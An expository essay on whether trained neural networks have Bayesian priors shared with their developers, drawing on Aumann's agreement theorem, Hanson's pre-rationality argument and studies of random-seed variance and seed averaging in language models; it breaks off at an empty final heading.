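# Whether learned AI systems share a prior with their developers

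## Priors, agreement, and what could count as a trained network's prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. The agent updates the prior by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a hypothesis proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Two agents who have the same prior and see the same evidence therefore reach the same posterior, but agents with different priors can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree.

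The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents with a shared prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge (each knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on), even if the agents have seen different evidence. AI systems now output probabilities, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant or that a bill will pass, and their developers (the people who choose a system's architecture, data and training objective) may have opinions about the same events. If a system and its developers share a prior, any gap between their probabilities comes from a difference in information, and exchanging the probabilities should close it. If they don't share a prior, the gap may remain however long they continue the exchange. Both cases assume that the system has something that can be called a prior, and developers do not ordinarily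 write one into a neural network.

Sharing a prior is different from being right. Forecasters are often tested for calibration. An agent is calibrated if the events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated. A colleague with a radar who says 90% on some mornings and 5% on others is also calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group of mornings and 5% of the second. The two disagree every day but may still share a prior, because the radar gives the colleague information that the first forecaster lacks.

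### Aumann's theorem

The proof represents what each agent knows using a finite list of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An agent's information partition sorts these states into cells. The agent can tell which cell the true state is in, but cannot tell apart the states within it. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, uses four states: someone is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, each with prior probability 25%. Suppose Ann learns the person's sex and Ben learns the person's age. If the person is an old woman, Ann's cell contains the two women and Ben's contains the two old people, so Ann gives "it's a woman" a probability of 100% and Ben gives it 50%. They share a prior, but their probabilities differ because their partitions differ.

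A fact is common knowledge between Ann and Ben if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Partitions let us find what is common knowledge without checking every level. We start with Ann's cell around the true state, add every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, then every cell of Ann's that overlaps the result, and continue until the set stops growing. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in the final set, M.

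Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, showed that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. The argument is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives the event E probability q. Then she gives it q in every one of her cells inside M, and M consists entirely of her cells. Adding up over those cells,

P(E and M) = sum of P(E | cell) × P(cell) = q × P(M),

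so q = P(E | M). But M also consists entirely of Ben's cells. If he gives E probability r throughout M, the same sum yields r = P(E | M). There is only one P, so q = r. The common prior enters at this last step and nowhere else. With two priors, Ann's number is her P(E | M), Ben's is his, and nothing forces them together.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and let E be the event that the state is 1 or 4. Ann can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and Ben can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. The true state is 1. Ann's probability for E is 1/2, as it would be in any state, and Ben's is 1/3. Each knows the other's probability, but they can still differ because Ben does not know that Ann knows his. He cannot rule out state 3, where Ann could not rule out state 4, in which Ben's probability would be 1.

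Now let them talk. Ben announces 1/3, which publicly excludes state 4. Had the state been 3, Ann would now know it and drop to 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, Ben excludes state 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, whose result Aaronson recounts, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement when the states are finite in number: as long as the opinions differ, some announcement must split a cell, split cells never rejoin, and there are only so many cells to split. (Aaronson has also put bounds on how much talk this takes.)

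He also derives a consequence that is easier to check than the theorem itself. Among Bayesians with a common prior, someone who has just stated her opinion should not be able to predict whether the reply will be higher or lower, because if she could, she should already have changed her opinion. If a developer can predict that a system will be more optimistic than she is, even after it has taken her view into account, she has evidence that one of the theorem's conditions fails.

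*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that substantial disagreement about an event remains impossible when an approximate condition replaces common knowledge. The agreement theorem therefore remains relevant to real conversations, even though they never reach the infinitely many levels of "she knows that he knows" that common knowledge requires. The shared prior is then the premise most in need of a defence.

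### The dispute over common priors

Economists and game theorists usually assume that all agents start from one prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. This is called the common prior assumption. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, traces the main argument for it to the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi held that perfectly rational agents with the same information must agree, because only differences in information or rationality could make them disagree. He also proposed criteria such agents could use to find the right prior, including simplicity and the principle of indifference (equal probability for cases that one has no reason to distinguish). Hanson (2006) instead argues for common priors from what agents believe about the origins of their priors.

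*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses "information" broadly enough to include experience, upbringing and genetic makeup. This makes the common prior assumption very hard to refute, because every difference between a network and its developers, including its architecture and training data, could count as information. The common prior would then belong to an imaginary point before either party had received any of that information. The assumption also loses most of its usefulness, because a theorem about agents who can infer one another's evidence from their stated probabilities helps little when that evidence includes a developer's genome and a network's entire training data.

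Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists had accepted personal utilities but resisted personal probabilities. Most economists build on Savage's theory of expected utility, which derives both from each person's own choices. One common answer is that a model with free choice of priors can explain anything. According to Hédoin, Morris replied that free choice of preferences is just as permissive, yet economists accept it. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting the claim that any outcome is possible without the common prior assumption.

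Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a distance δ between a group's beliefs and the nearest case of a common prior. At distance δ, it cannot be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain δ times the largest sum at stake in a bet. Further information can only shrink the distance. For a developer and a system, this is more useful than the original result for exact common priors, since nobody should expect two such different things to match exactly.

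Morris also argued that if people had common priors, they could not publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Purely speculative trade also happens in financial markets, though a common prior should rule it out. Under a common prior, someone's willingness to sell a share is evidence that the share is worth less than the asking price.

The objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (Gul, 1998) concerns what the word "prior" refers to. On one reading, the agents actually held these probabilities at an earlier stage, before anyone had private information. Nothing in Bayesianism implies that they held the same ones or knew each other's. On the other reading, there was no such stage. The model records only the agents' current beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on, and the prior is a notational convenience for writing these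 down. In that case, according to the paper's abstract, the prior stage is meaningless and so is any assumption about it.

Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier stage may be hypothetical. If agents with the same information would have the same probabilities, and all update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior, whether or not they ever held it. Hédoin objects that the first condition just restates the common prior assumption, and he seems right.

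Gul's second reading has a better answer. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, restate versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage, and a related line of work turns it into a test of agents' present beliefs. Roughly, those beliefs fit a common prior when no outsider could arrange bets that all the agents would accept and on which the outsider could not lose. The assumption therefore has content even for agents without a past, though there is no proof that rational agents must satisfy it.

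Hédoin mentions the economist Herbert Gintis's remark that common priors "are the product of common culture". If Gintis is right, whether two parties share a prior depends on their histories, which have to be examined case by case. A language model that has learned from its developers' libraries and websites shares at least part of that history with them.

### What else the theorem takes for granted

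Sharing a prior and updating on it correctly do not guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman (2015) found four assumptions in Aumann's proof that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. The two that matter most for AI systems are that the agents have common knowledge of which prior they share, and common knowledge that each updates by Bayes' rule.

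His counterexamples are small enough to check by hand. One has six states and two agents, Evens and Odds. Evens has the partition {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and the uniform prior in every state. Odds has the partition {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}. His prior is also uniform in states 1 to 3, but in states 4 to 6 it puts 4/9 on state 5 and 1/9 on each of the others. In every state, Evens gives probability 1/2 to the state being even. Odds always gives 1/3, because one of the three equally likely states in his lower cell is even, and the two even states in his upper cell have 1/9 + 1/9 out of 6/9. If the true state is 1, both agents hold the uniform prior, both update correctly, and their probabilities are common knowledge, yet they disagree. The possibility that Odds might have had another prior is enough to allow this. In a second example, the agents always share a prior and it is common knowledge that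 they do, but not which prior they share, and their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/2.

Another of Lederman's pairs, Arnheim and Diotima, have common knowledge of their uniform prior over six states. Arnheim can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4, 5, 6}. Diotima updates by Bayes' rule in states 1 and 2, but in the other four she would wrongly put 1/2 on state 6 and 1/6 on each of states 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the state is 1, and each gives the probability that it is either 1 or 6. Arnheim says 1/3 and Diotima says 1/2, as they would in every state, and neither has made an error. Their disagreement persists because of the error Diotima would have made in other states.

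This applies more directly to trained networks than to people. A developer may have good reason to think that a system handled one question as a Bayesian would, but no reason to think it would have done so on every question it might have faced instead. This also weakens Morris's reductio. If agents who share a prior can disagree publicly, then neither public disagreement nor a lasting gap between a developer's estimate and a system's proves that their priors differ.

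Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, ask how weak an assumption can replace the common prior and still guarantee agreement. They propose local consistency, which requires two agents to give the same probabilities wherever they could have exactly the same information, but lets them differ elsewhere. Agreement still follows if each agent is also certain of its own probabilities and treats whatever it is certain of as part of its information. Local consistency is closer than a common prior to something an experimenter can check, since she can give a person and a model the same facts and compare their answers. But agreement can fail without the additional conditions. In the paper's opening example, two agents share a prior that puts all its weight on a state that turns out to be false, and they assign probabilities 1 and 0 to the same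 event even though each is certain of the other's probability.

### Two draws from an urn

An urn is either mostly red, with two-thirds of its balls red, or mostly blue, with one-third red. The developer draws a ball in private, notes the colour and puts it back. The system does the same. A red ball is twice as likely if the urn is mostly red, so drawing one doubles the odds on "mostly red", and drawing a blue ball halves them.

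Suppose the developer and the system both start from a prior of 0.5 for "mostly red", and both know this. The developer draws red, which raises her odds from 1:1 to 2:1, and she reports 2/3. The system draws blue and reports 1/3. Each can infer the other's draw from the report. The red and blue draws cancel, so both finish at 0.5. Their reports differed although their priors were the same, and one exchange removed the difference.

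If only the system's prior changes, to 0.8, the two reports match. The developer again draws red and reports 2/3. The system starts at odds of 4 to 1, draws blue, falls to 2 to 1, and also reports 2/3. The reports match because the different priors and opposite evidence happen to offset each other, but an onlooker who saw only the reports would think the developer and the system thought alike.

If each knows the other's prior, each can infer the other's draw. The developer learns that the system drew a blue ball and returns to 0.5, while the system learns that the developer drew a red ball and returns to 0.8. Pooling all their evidence has moved them from agreement to disagreement. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because their priors differ. The betting test detects the disagreement. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from the developer for 55 cents that pays a dollar if the urn is mostly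 red, sell it to the system for 75 cents, and keep 20 cents whatever the urn contains.

If instead each wrongly assumes that the other shares its own prior, each ends up at the other's prior. Only a red draw moves a prior of 0.5 to 2/3, so the developer concludes that the system drew red, counts two red balls and moves to 0.8. Only a blue draw moves a prior of 0.8 to 2/3, so the system concludes that the developer drew blue, counts two blue balls and moves to 0.5. Neither could tell from the first reports that it had misread the other's evidence. A second round would reveal a mistake, because the developer expects to hear 0.8 and hears 0.5, while the system expects 0.5 and hears 0.8. They would still learn only that some assumption was false, which could be the shared prior, the updating rule or the honesty of the report.

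So two parties can report the same probability without sharing a prior, and without both being calibrated. If half the urns are mostly red, the developer's report of 2/3 after drawing red is exactly right. The system's report of 2/3 after drawing blue is too high, because only a third of the urns from which it draws blue are mostly red.

### How a neural network comes by its probabilities

The system in the urn example had a prior because the example supplied one. A neural network is a formula that uses a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input (an image, a stretch of text) into an output, often a list of probabilities. Its developers first set the weights at random. In gradient training, a program runs the network on data, scores the error with a formula called the loss, computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and nudges every weight in the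 direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these steps, typically a very large number of times, without ever multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

A language model first goes through this in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The standard loss is smallest on average when the model's probabilities match how often words actually follow one another. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards calibration about text, which is different from calibration about the things text describes, such as tumours.

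Post-training is any training that comes after that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare the model's answers, and the program shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they prefer. People may prefer a probability that sounds sensible, whether or not it matches any frequency.

In in-context learning, examples in the prompt change a model's predictions without changing its weights. Given a run of coin tosses, a language model may change the probability it assigns to heads on the next toss, much as a Bayesian would. Of all a language model's behaviour, this looks most like updating on evidence, and it is a large part of why people talk about such models having priors.

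### Four things that people call a network's prior

A prior is always prior to some particular evidence. For a person, it is often clear which evidence is meant, but a network takes in evidence at several stages, and researchers have applied the word at different stages. Lederman distinguishes two ways of understanding a Bayesian's prior that help to sort these uses. The prior may be a distribution that the agent held at an earlier time, or it may be a disposition, meaning how confident the agent would be if it had less information than it has now.

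The prior over functions comes nearest to the earlier-time reading. It is the frequency with which each possible function from inputs to outputs would appear if the weights of a fixed architecture were drawn endlessly from the distribution that the developers use for initialization. A network with three yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output can compute 2⁸ = 256 functions, so its prior is a list of 256 numbers that sum to one. A Bayesian would rule out every function that conflicts with the training data. The probability of "yes" on a new input would then be the share of the remaining weight that belongs to functions answering "yes". Gradient training follows one path from one random draw to one final function, and experiments are needed to test whether such paths end where the Bayesian calculation predicts. The prior belongs to the initialization procedure rather than to any network it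 produces, because a single freshly initialized network computes a single function.

Another candidate for a trained network's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible answers when the prompt contains no evidence bearing on the question. These probabilities already reflect all the training data, so they resemble a posterior relative to that data but are a prior relative to the prompt. This candidate fits the dispositional reading almost exactly. The practical difficulty is that a question must be worded somehow, and changing the wording can change the probabilities.

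A researcher infers an elicited prior from a trained model's answers to a set of prompts, by working out which prior would have produced those answers under some assumption about how the model updates. The urn example shows how much the result depends on that assumption. If a system reports 2/3 after a blue ball and it updates by Bayes' rule, its prior was 0.8. If it gives evidence only half its proper weight, so that a blue ball divides the odds by the square root of two instead of by two, the same report implies a prior of about 0.74, and a researcher cannot tell from the report alone which case is true.

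The last candidate for a model's prior is the probability that a chat model states, after post-training, when someone asks how likely an event is without giving any evidence. The model produces this number the same way it produces any other text, so the number may differ from the probability that the same weights compute for the event when nobody asks for one.

The developer directly chooses only the prior over functions, and she usually does so without knowing what that prior is. She sets the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, which together fix the probability of every function, but she tends to pick them because networks built that way train well. She also influences the trained weights' predictions through the data and the objective, but she doesn't directly control those predictions unless she generates the data herself from a distribution she has written down.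 The elicited prior also depends on the researcher's prompts and assumptions, and the report after post-training depends on which answers the raters liked. We can infer little about the developer's beliefs even from the prior over functions, because scaling the initial weights to make training run smoothly, for example, doesn't express an opinion on how often tumours are malignant.

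## A robot whose programmer picks its prior by a coin toss

If a developer trains two networks with the same program on the same data, they usually end up with somewhat different probabilities, because each run starts from different random weights. If one of them learns that its probabilities came from chance, can it rationally keep them? The economist Robin Hanson asks this question about people in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). He imagines a man who has an equal chance of inheriting his mother's optimism gene or his father's pessimism gene, and a sister who has the same chances in a separate draw. If he is more hopeful than she is only because of this lottery, it may be irrational for him to stay that way. Likewise, someone who is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that an experimenter put the conviction into his brain, should probably drop it.

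### The pre-rationality condition

In the standard models behind Aumann's theorem, each agent's prior is the same in every state. Nobody in such a model can be unsure of anyone's prior, so nobody can have beliefs about how the priors arose. Hanson allows for such beliefs by using extended states. Each is a pair (ω, p), where ω is an ordinary state and p = (p₁, …, pₙ) lists the prior that each of the n agents received. Agent i's pre-prior, qᵢ, is a probability distribution over these pairs. It represents what he would have believed before he knew anything, including which prior he would get. No real agent was ever in that position, but the pre-prior lets us write down his views about how genes, upbringing or anything else produce priors.

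Hanson then imposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality. For every ordinary event E,

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

If we condition an agent's pre-prior on the fact that the agents received these particular priors, we must get that agent's own prior back. The agent treats the assignment of priors as evidence, which his prior already takes into account. Different agents may have different pre-priors, because this requirement only relates each agent's own beliefs to one another.

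Two of Hanson's theorems follow because the right-hand side contains only the agent's own prior. The first is that, given the agent's own prior, the other agents' priors are independent of E. The agent must therefore think that those priors can predict events only in so far as they predict his own. The second theorem, which we get by averaging over the others' priors, is that qᵢ(E | pᵢ) = pᵢ(E). This means that the agent must regard his own prior as informative about events, and must think that E would have been more likely if his prior had given it a higher probability.

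A corollary is that if an agent thinks E would have been just as likely had he and another agent received each other's priors, then the two priors give E the same probability. This follows because, under the condition, his probability for E is P(E) if he received P and P′(E) if he received P′.

Hanson's example has two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open (infinite) or closed (finite). Suppose the first astronomer's prior gives "open" a probability of 0.8 and the second's gives it 0.3, and both think beforehand that this assignment of priors and the reverse are equally likely. The first astronomer must then give "open" a probability of 0.8 under the actual assignment and 0.3 under the reverse. By Bayes' rule, he must believe that the actual assignment had a probability of 0.4/0.55, or 73%, if the universe is open and 0.1/0.45, or 22%, if it is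 closed. The same calculation with the second astronomer's prior gives 27% and 78%. Each must therefore believe that the process that assigned the priors tended to give him or her the more accurate one, and they can't both be right about that.

This is the origin dispute of the paper's title. If the astronomers agreed on how likely "open" was given each possible deal, the left-hand sides of their two conditions would be equal, and so would their priors. Agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same priors. Ordinary genetics supports neither astronomer, because under Mendel's rules siblings have the same chances of inheriting a gene, and those chances don't depend on the size of the universe. Hanson thinks the usual accounts of how children pick up beliefs from visible adults don't support either astronomer.

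People learn about genetics during their lives, but a pre-agent would know nothing about it. Hanson handles this by conditioning both sides on background information B, such as Mendel's rules, and the results still hold. His later essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors* restates the conclusion that a pre-rational agent whose prior differs from other people's must believe "my prior had special origins". The easy way to avoid that belief is to have the same prior as everyone else. Hanson's argument needs only consistency among a single agent's beliefs, a weaker premise than Harsanyi's, though agents can still escape the conclusion by disputing the origins of their priors.

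### Two coins

Wei Dai, who wrote two essays on Hanson's idea, replaced the gene with a coin. A programmer is building a robot that must predict one toss of coin A. He first tosses a separate coin, B. If B lands heads, he gives the robot an optimistic prior, O, under which A has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. If B lands tails, he gives it a pessimistic prior, P, under which the chance is 0.4.

The robot wakes up with prior O, reads Hanson's paper and asks where its prior came from. The programmer tells it about coin B and assures it that the two coins have nothing to do with each other. The robot now looks for a pre-prior q that fits this story and is also pre-rational. Pre-rationality requires

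q(A heads | robot received O) = 0.6 and q(A heads | robot received P) = 0.4.

If q makes the coins independent, both of these probabilities must equal q(A heads). But one has to be 0.6 and the other 0.4, so no pre-prior can make the coins independent and give both values. This holds even if coin B is biased, as long as it could have landed either way.

It helps to see what the robot would have to believe instead. If B is fair, the condition forces these joint probabilities:

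| | A lands heads | A lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot received O | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Robot received P | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In the first column, O accounts for 0.3 out of 0.5, so the robot would have to believe that if A lands heads, B had a 60% chance of giving it the optimistic prior. But the programmer has told it that B carries no information about A.

If it takes his word, it will say that A has a 0.6 chance of heads whichever prior B had picked. That satisfies the first equation and breaks the second, but it doesn't break any law of probability, because the robot's actual beliefs about A and B are coherent. Any fault would be in its beliefs about a robot that it might have been.

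### How could the robot repair its prior?

Hanson suggested in discussion that the agent should trust its pre-prior and change its prior to fit. It would treat "O" as just a label and adopt the probability of heads that its pre-prior gives, conditional on having received the prior with that label. Wei Dai objected that this leaves the robot's prior unchanged. The optimistic robot's pre-prior gives heads 0.6 whichever prior it was assigned, so the robot stays at 0.6. The pessimistic robot would likewise stay at 0.4.

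Wei Dai's essay *Reflections on Pre-Rationality* proposes another solution. The two possible robots are mirror images of each other, and each can infer that the other reasons the same way. If the optimistic robot moves to 0.5, it can conclude that the pessimistic one would have moved there too. Only 0.5 works this way, because it is the only number midway between their priors. The two robots can therefore agree on 0.5 without communicating, even though only one of them exists.

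This works only because 0.6 and 0.4 are equally far from 0.5. If the programmer had chosen between 0.9 and 0.4, the robots could have averaged the probabilities to get 0.65, or averaged the log odds to get a probability of 0.71. Symmetry alone would not be a reason to prefer either method.

Wei Dai also suspected that the argument proved too much. If we should treat our priors as information about how nature made us, perhaps we should treat our preferences the same way, and then everyone should want the same things. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world, which stays the same when the believer changes, whereas preferences are about the person who has them. His answer seems good enough for beliefs about coins and tumours.

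The AI researcher Abram Demski agreed with Hanson that something seems wrong with the robot's position. But his essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* argues that the condition describes a state without giving the robot a way to reach it. Learning the background information B was supposed to make us pre-rational. For example, once we learn that a random gene made us optimistic, we should move towards the average of our species. But the robot knows everything about the coin toss that picked its prior, and its beliefs haven't changed. Hanson's paper doesn't say what a prior must be like for the right B to have this effect.

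Demski gives a case in which it would. Suppose cosmic rays sometimes alter a robot's stored beliefs. Its designers can't block every ray, but they can build the robot to correct itself when it finds evidence that a ray hit a particular memory cell. Here B is the fact that the ray hit that cell. The robot can correct itself because its designers foresaw the problem and gave it a prior that covers such hits.

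Hanson answered that researchers have to collect constraints on rationality one at a time, and that nobody should expect an algorithm that makes an agent fully rational from any starting point. Demski accepted that Hanson didn't need to provide a complete method, much as the first paper on Nash equilibrium didn't have to explain how players would reach one. But he pointed out that Wei Dai had asked only for advice for one robot that was already rational by every ordinary standard. He also doubted that a condition on pre-priors could constrain agents who don't have them.

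### Riana's robot and Sally's robot

One commenter thought a robot could have good reason to violate the condition. In his story, a lottery with three-digit tickets gives out kits for building robots. Rational Riana wins one and builds a robot that gives every ticket a 1/1000 chance of winning. If Superstitious Sally had won instead, her robot would have given her next ticket a 1/10 chance, because she thinks her own tickets are lucky.

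For Riana's robot to be pre-rational, it must believe that if Sally had built it, her next ticket really would have had a 1/10 chance. Instead, it believes that the chance would still have been 1/1000 and that Sally's robot would have been wrong. That doesn't seem irrational.

Hanson agreed that Riana's robot is not pre-rational as he had defined the term. Anyone who reasonably believes "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" violates the condition. He said he mainly wanted to show the narrower result that people who aren't crazy, and who commonly believe this of one another, do not agree to disagree. This is a large concession, because both robots violate the condition in the same way but only one of them has made a mistake about lotteries.

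Unlike the coin-toss robot, Riana's robot can explain why its prior came from a better source than the alternative. Riana worked out the chance from the number of possible tickets. A more modest rule would be that an agent may prefer its own prior to another it could have had only if it can give such an explanation. Under this rule, Riana's robot may prefer its prior, but the robot whose prior depended on coin B may not. We can also apply the rule to a real network by asking which of the things that shaped its probabilities were connected with the truth, since only some of them were.

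### The seed as coin B

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers tend to pick numbers such as 42 or 1234. The seed is as irrelevant as coin B to questions about the world, except those about the network itself.

Seeds also provide a clean test of Hanson's argument, because he counts differences in experience as differences in information. If two networks have the same architecture and data but different seeds, a difference in information can't justify their disagreement. They share a prior over functions, but the seed can change the probabilities that the trained networks assign before they see any evidence in a prompt.

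D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, often change a model more than developers had assumed. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. They varied these details in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, then tested the resulting models on unfamiliar kinds of input. Models that had done equally well on familiar data behaved differently from one another, and some had learned different shortcuts.

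*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison for language models. It compares ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but it did affect which answers the models chose. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a question with four equally popular options, models trained from two different seeds would therefore choose the same one about 62% of the time.

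Models with similar accuracy can still disagree a lot. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two models that are each right on 60% of questions but may agree on as few as 20%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small variations in training medical AI changed the predictions for individual patients, while overall performance remained statistically indistinguishable. A patient's diagnosis might therefore depend on which model a hospital chose, even though a hospital that compared only average scores would see no reason to prefer one.

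Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart the next-word probabilities of five of the Pythia seeds were. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities). At the start, every network gives all words nearly equal probability, so the seeds hardly differ. They become still more alike as they learn how common each word is. Then, between about step 256 and step 2,000 of 143,000, they begin to use context and move sharply apart, even though each keeps getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly come together again, while the smallest ones end up about as far apart as they began.

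Coin B directly sets the prior of Wei Dai's robot to 0.6 or 0.4, whereas the seed gives each network almost the same initial predictions about the next word but a different way of learning from the data. Fehlauer and colleagues found that networks with different seeds ended up with similar predictions for common words and function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words were further apart after training than before.

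*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of grammar, compared three seeds across 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training set-up. The median gap between the best and worst seeds' learning scores was only 0.020, but in a tenth of the combinations it was at least 0.160. The gaps tended to be large for the phenomena on which the models were least accurate. Priors also matter most where there is little evidence.

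We know less about large models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights from three seeds and found a spread of 1.6 percentage points on a grammar test. This difference in average score is small, but the Pythia runs show that similar averages are little evidence that models agree on individual questions. The larger Pythia models reconverged, which gives some reason to expect less disagreement at greater scale. However, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which language models kept recognizable traces of their training seed.

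### Why the choice of data is different

Developers commonly choose data by experiment rather than by a coin toss. *DataDecide* (2025) describes the practice of training small models on several collections of text and using the one that gives the best results for the large model. Its own experiments compare 25 collections on ten tests. If the correct answers to those tests had been different, another collection might have been chosen, whereas a developer who picked 42 as her random seed would still have picked 42. The choice of data can therefore depend on the truth in roughly the way that Hanson requires of a prior's origin.

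Data also tend to affect average behaviour more than the random seed does. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared three methods of selecting text across 36 training runs. The same method performed best with every seed, and the standard deviation between seeds was below 0.7 percentage points.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a more striking contrast in tiny models trained on problems with equal parts correct and incorrect solutions. When all the errors followed a single false rule, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one in 47% of pairs. When the errors were divided between two false rules, they did so in 79%. Changing the seed moved these figures by only one or two points. But the correct answers' share of the probability, measured against all the false answers together, stayed at about 48%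 in both cases. The second mixture had split the probability of error between two answers, so each was less probable on its own. The data determined both the total probability of error and how it was divided, and the seed had little influence on either.

An effect of data need not be connected with the truth. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the political balance of the data used in post-training. Unbalanced data made the models exaggerate the imbalance, and the pattern appeared with all three seeds. The developer's reason for choosing the data matters. If she chose such a mixture because it was cheap to license, it would be no better a reason for political opinions than coin B.

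### Should a developer average over seeds?

Commenters on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* argued about whether averaging priors can help when every prior comes from chance. One imagined that each person rolls a die for each of many propositions and takes a tenth of the result as the prior probability that the proposition is true. The average is 0.35, but he saw no reason to switch to it from a rolled number, since he considered both worthless. Another replied that averaging lowers the expected squared error because it removes the variance without changing the bias.

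The reply is correct. A die roll divided by ten has a variance of 0.029, and because the rolls are independent of the truth, replacing them with their average, 0.35, reduces the expected squared error by exactly that amount, whatever share of the propositions are true. The average may still be a bad estimate.

The usual way to pool networks is to average their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the networks' probabilities for each word, then rescaling the means so that they sum to one. The geometric means sum to at most one, so rescaling never lowers them. The pooled model's loss on any word therefore can't exceed the average loss of its members.

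For a yes-or-no question, averaging logits is the same as averaging log-odds, and the commenters noticed that it doesn't matter whether we do this before or after updating. Suppose networks trained from two seeds give an event odds of 9:1 and 3:2. Averaging their log-odds gives the geometric mean of the odds, about 3.7:1. If evidence then doubles both odds, they become 18:1 and 3:1, and their geometric mean is about 7.3:1, which is exactly double apart from rounding. So a developer who pools the trained networks' answers this way gets the same result as if she had pooled their priors first, provided that the networks all update correctly on the evidence in the prompt.

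In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much pooling helps in practice. They trained language models repeatedly on a fixed stock of 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged the logits of models that differed only in their seed. From the trend in their results, they estimated that the loss of a single model would never fall below 3.43, however large the model was. They estimated that pooling ever more models of 300 million weights would bring the loss down to 3.34, and pooling three was enough to beat 3.43. Better settings for the individual models lowered the limit for pooling to 3.27. The gain can't come from combining information, because every model learned from the same text.

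This result is evidence against any single seed having a special origin. Under Hanson's first theorem, a pre-rational network must treat the other seeds' priors as uninformative about the next word, given its own prior. But the other seeds' predictions improve on its own.

A developer can sometimes do better by keeping only the best seed. Two of the ten largest Pythia runs had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, and it makes more sense to discard such runs than to average them in. When no run has failed like this, high-scoring seeds are often just lucky. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports only a weak relation between validation and test scores across many runs of a language model retrained on one task. It also proves that if the pool of runs is calibrated, individual runs must vary in their scores on a finite test set.

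If the pool of seeds is calibrated, the developer can estimate the error rate by comparing two networks on unlabelled images. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that two seeds from such a pool disagree, on average, exactly as often as a single seed is wrong. For example, calibration means that among the images that 70% of seeds label "tumour", 70% do show tumours. A random seed labels a healthy image "tumour" in 0.7 × 0.3 of these cases and misses a tumour in 0.3 × 0.7, so it is wrong 42% of the time. Two random seeds give different labels in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 of cases, which is also 42%.

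So a developer with enough compute to average over seeds should generally do so. Running eight networks takes eight times as much compute as running one, but Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate a pool of eight and kept 83% of the improvement. They deliberately used scarce data, and the benefit is probably smaller when there is enough text to settle most questions.

However, averaging doesn't give the system its developer's prior. It removes one accident from the system's history but doesn't change the architecture, data or objective. The developer's own prior also depends on accidents, including her genes. The corollary about exchanged priors is of little use here too, because no natural lottery could have swapped her prior with the network's. She can believe that the two priors arose in very different ways and that one way was more reliable. Hanson's argument permits this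 kind of origin dispute.

### What can the network do by itself?

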